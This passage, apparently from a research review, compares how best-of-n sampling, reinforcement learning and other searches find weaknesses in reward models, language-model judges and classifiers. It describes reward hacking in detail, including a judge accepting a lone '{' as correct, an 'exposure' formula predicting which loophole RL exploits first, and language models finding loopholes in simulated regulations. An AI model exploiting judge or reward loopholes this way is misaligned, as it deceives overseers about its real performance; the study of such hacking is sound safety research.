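| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 47% | 65% |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 33% | 22% |

Both methods favour the same two errors in somewhat different proportions, and each has an average true score of about 0.40. Optimising harder shifts both towards E. If the reward model instead overrates the common answer A, both methods lower the true score from the start. In this example, which answer the reward model overrates matters more than the choice of method. But the formula describes an ideal result, and a real RL run may never sample an answer as rare as E.

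Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the comparison with a larger, 70-billion-parameter judge and varied the amount of preference data. The best achievable gain in true score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, the results hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M.

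Aouad and colleagues found that the same law fitted both best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates ideal RL. This suggests that best-of-n and RL face the same limit in principle. But they did not train a language model with RL, so their result doesn't show that a real RL run exploits the same errors as sampling.

### Which weakness RL finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied which errors RL exploits. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, and one accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

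Lyu and colleagues predicted that RL would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, defined as the number of rewarded uses expected per training step:

exposure = responses per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Each step used 256 responses. If the model produces a pattern in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 3.1 accepted responses per step will contain that pattern. If the model produces another pattern in only 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the figure is about 1.2. Reinforcement learning should therefore favor the first pattern, even though the judge rejects it more often.

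The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the pattern the model produced most often. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

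The language model produced such patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. Three runs without this addition showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments explain which planted pattern RL ends up exploiting, but they don't measure how often RL would discover a weakness unaided.

Exposure also suggests why sampling and RL may begin with the same weakness. Best-of-n draws from the original language model, so it too finds a pattern in proportion to how often the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Unlike best-of-n, RL then makes the pattern more common. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues did not test best-of-n.

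### Whether a trained agent repeats one trick

In most of Lyu and colleagues' runs with exploitation, a single pattern became dominant. In some runs, another pattern later became common too, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. RL can thus replace one trick with a better one, as long as the model still produces the better one occasionally.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that trained models collapse to a template, and that the RL algorithm most resistant to this varies with model size. The reward in that test was extreme and deliberately favoured the template, so the collapse shows what RL does with an easy exploit but doesn't show how varied its discoveries usually are.

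In the Windows malware experiments, the RL agent relied mostly on one operation, but so did random choice on three of the four collections. A shared dominant weakness can therefore make any search method look repetitive.

RL found a wider variety of tricks when researchers blocked each one after its discovery. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, had language models look for profitable strategies in simulated regulations, some with loopholes that had existed in real rules. After each success, the training process patched the loophole. All methods had the same number of attempts in 32 historical cases.

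| Method | Saw the patches | Learned from rewards | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | no | no | 53.8% |
| Repeated prompting | yes | no | 42.8% |
| RL | yes | yes | 61.3% |

RL's lead over best-of-n isn't a clean test of which method finds more varied loopholes, because RL received the patches and best-of-n didn't. The patches alone can't explain the lead, since repeated prompting also received them and did worse than best-of-n. But they forced RL to change its strategy, and without them it might have kept using the first loophole that earned a high reward. The targets were also simulated rules instead of classifiers, and the recall figures don't show whether the methods found the same loopholes.

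### Whether protection carries over

A defence that removes errors should help against every search that would have found them. On images, training on adversarial inputs made with gradients also helps against the Square Attack. That attack fooled Krone and colleagues' ordinary classifier on every image. A classifier given the standard version of this training still classified 53.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after the attack was run with the same budget, as the table of defences shows.

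Training with gradient attacks also protects against RIBA, an attack inspired by RL. RIBA fooled that classifier every time, but it succeeded on only 18% of images against Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which was trained this way.

Zou and colleagues used a weaker kind of training, based on gradient attacks that take a single step of 3/255. Under AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack, this training raised the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 11.6% to 19.6% and the RL-trained network's from 12.0% to 32.4%. Against PGD, which had a much larger budget, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy stayed at 5.0%, so training at one budget may not protect a network against attacks with a larger one.

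Other repairs are much narrower. McFadden and colleagues found that retraining Android malware detectors against half of the available operations left them open to attacks that used the other half. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the language model exploited a different pattern each time. They had planted 14 patterns, so the model had plenty of alternatives.

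The difference may lie in how many changes the training covers. A gradient attack on an image can move every pixel value in either direction, so training against it covers a wide range of changes, while a rule that rejects "{" covers only one. Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining with mined replacement rules was probably closer to the narrow end, but they tested it only on the rules they had used.

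None of these experiments trained an image classifier against random search alone and then tested it with RL, or the reverse. The evidence that protection carries over from one attack to another therefore comes mainly from defences trained with gradients.

### Three searches, three kinds of weakness?

One proposal is that each search finds a different kind of weakness: random search finds fragility around single inputs, RL finds weaknesses it can reuse, and rule mining finds shortcuts the classifier learned from the data. The experiments support parts of this proposal.

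| Proposed link | Measured support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Random search and single inputs | The Square Attack searches afresh on each image | Its starting stripes alone fooled one network on at least half of the images |
| RL and reusable weaknesses | Domico and colleagues' agent succeeded as often on new images as on its training images | RIBA and PatchAttack learn afresh on each image |
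| Rule mining and shortcuts | Wallace and colleagues' trigger phrases matched known biases in the training data | Adding a second question mark causes errors without any known link to such a bias |

The rest is inference. A search that starts afresh on every input doesn't test whether its changes would work on other inputs, so its results can look like isolated faults even when many inputs share one weakness. The stripes show how misleading this can be. A search can also reuse successful changes without RL, as the bandit used against malware detectors and the lookup table for mortgage applications both did.

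The pattern therefore seems to depend more on what a search keeps from one input to the next than on its algorithm. A direct test would run all three searches on the same classifier, with the same allowed changes, and apply each successful change to a thousand other inputs. If random search's changes worked on 5% of those inputs and the agent's on 50%, that would support the proposal that the agent finds more general weaknesses. If both worked on 50%, the two searches would have found equally general weaknesses, though only the agent was built to reuse them.
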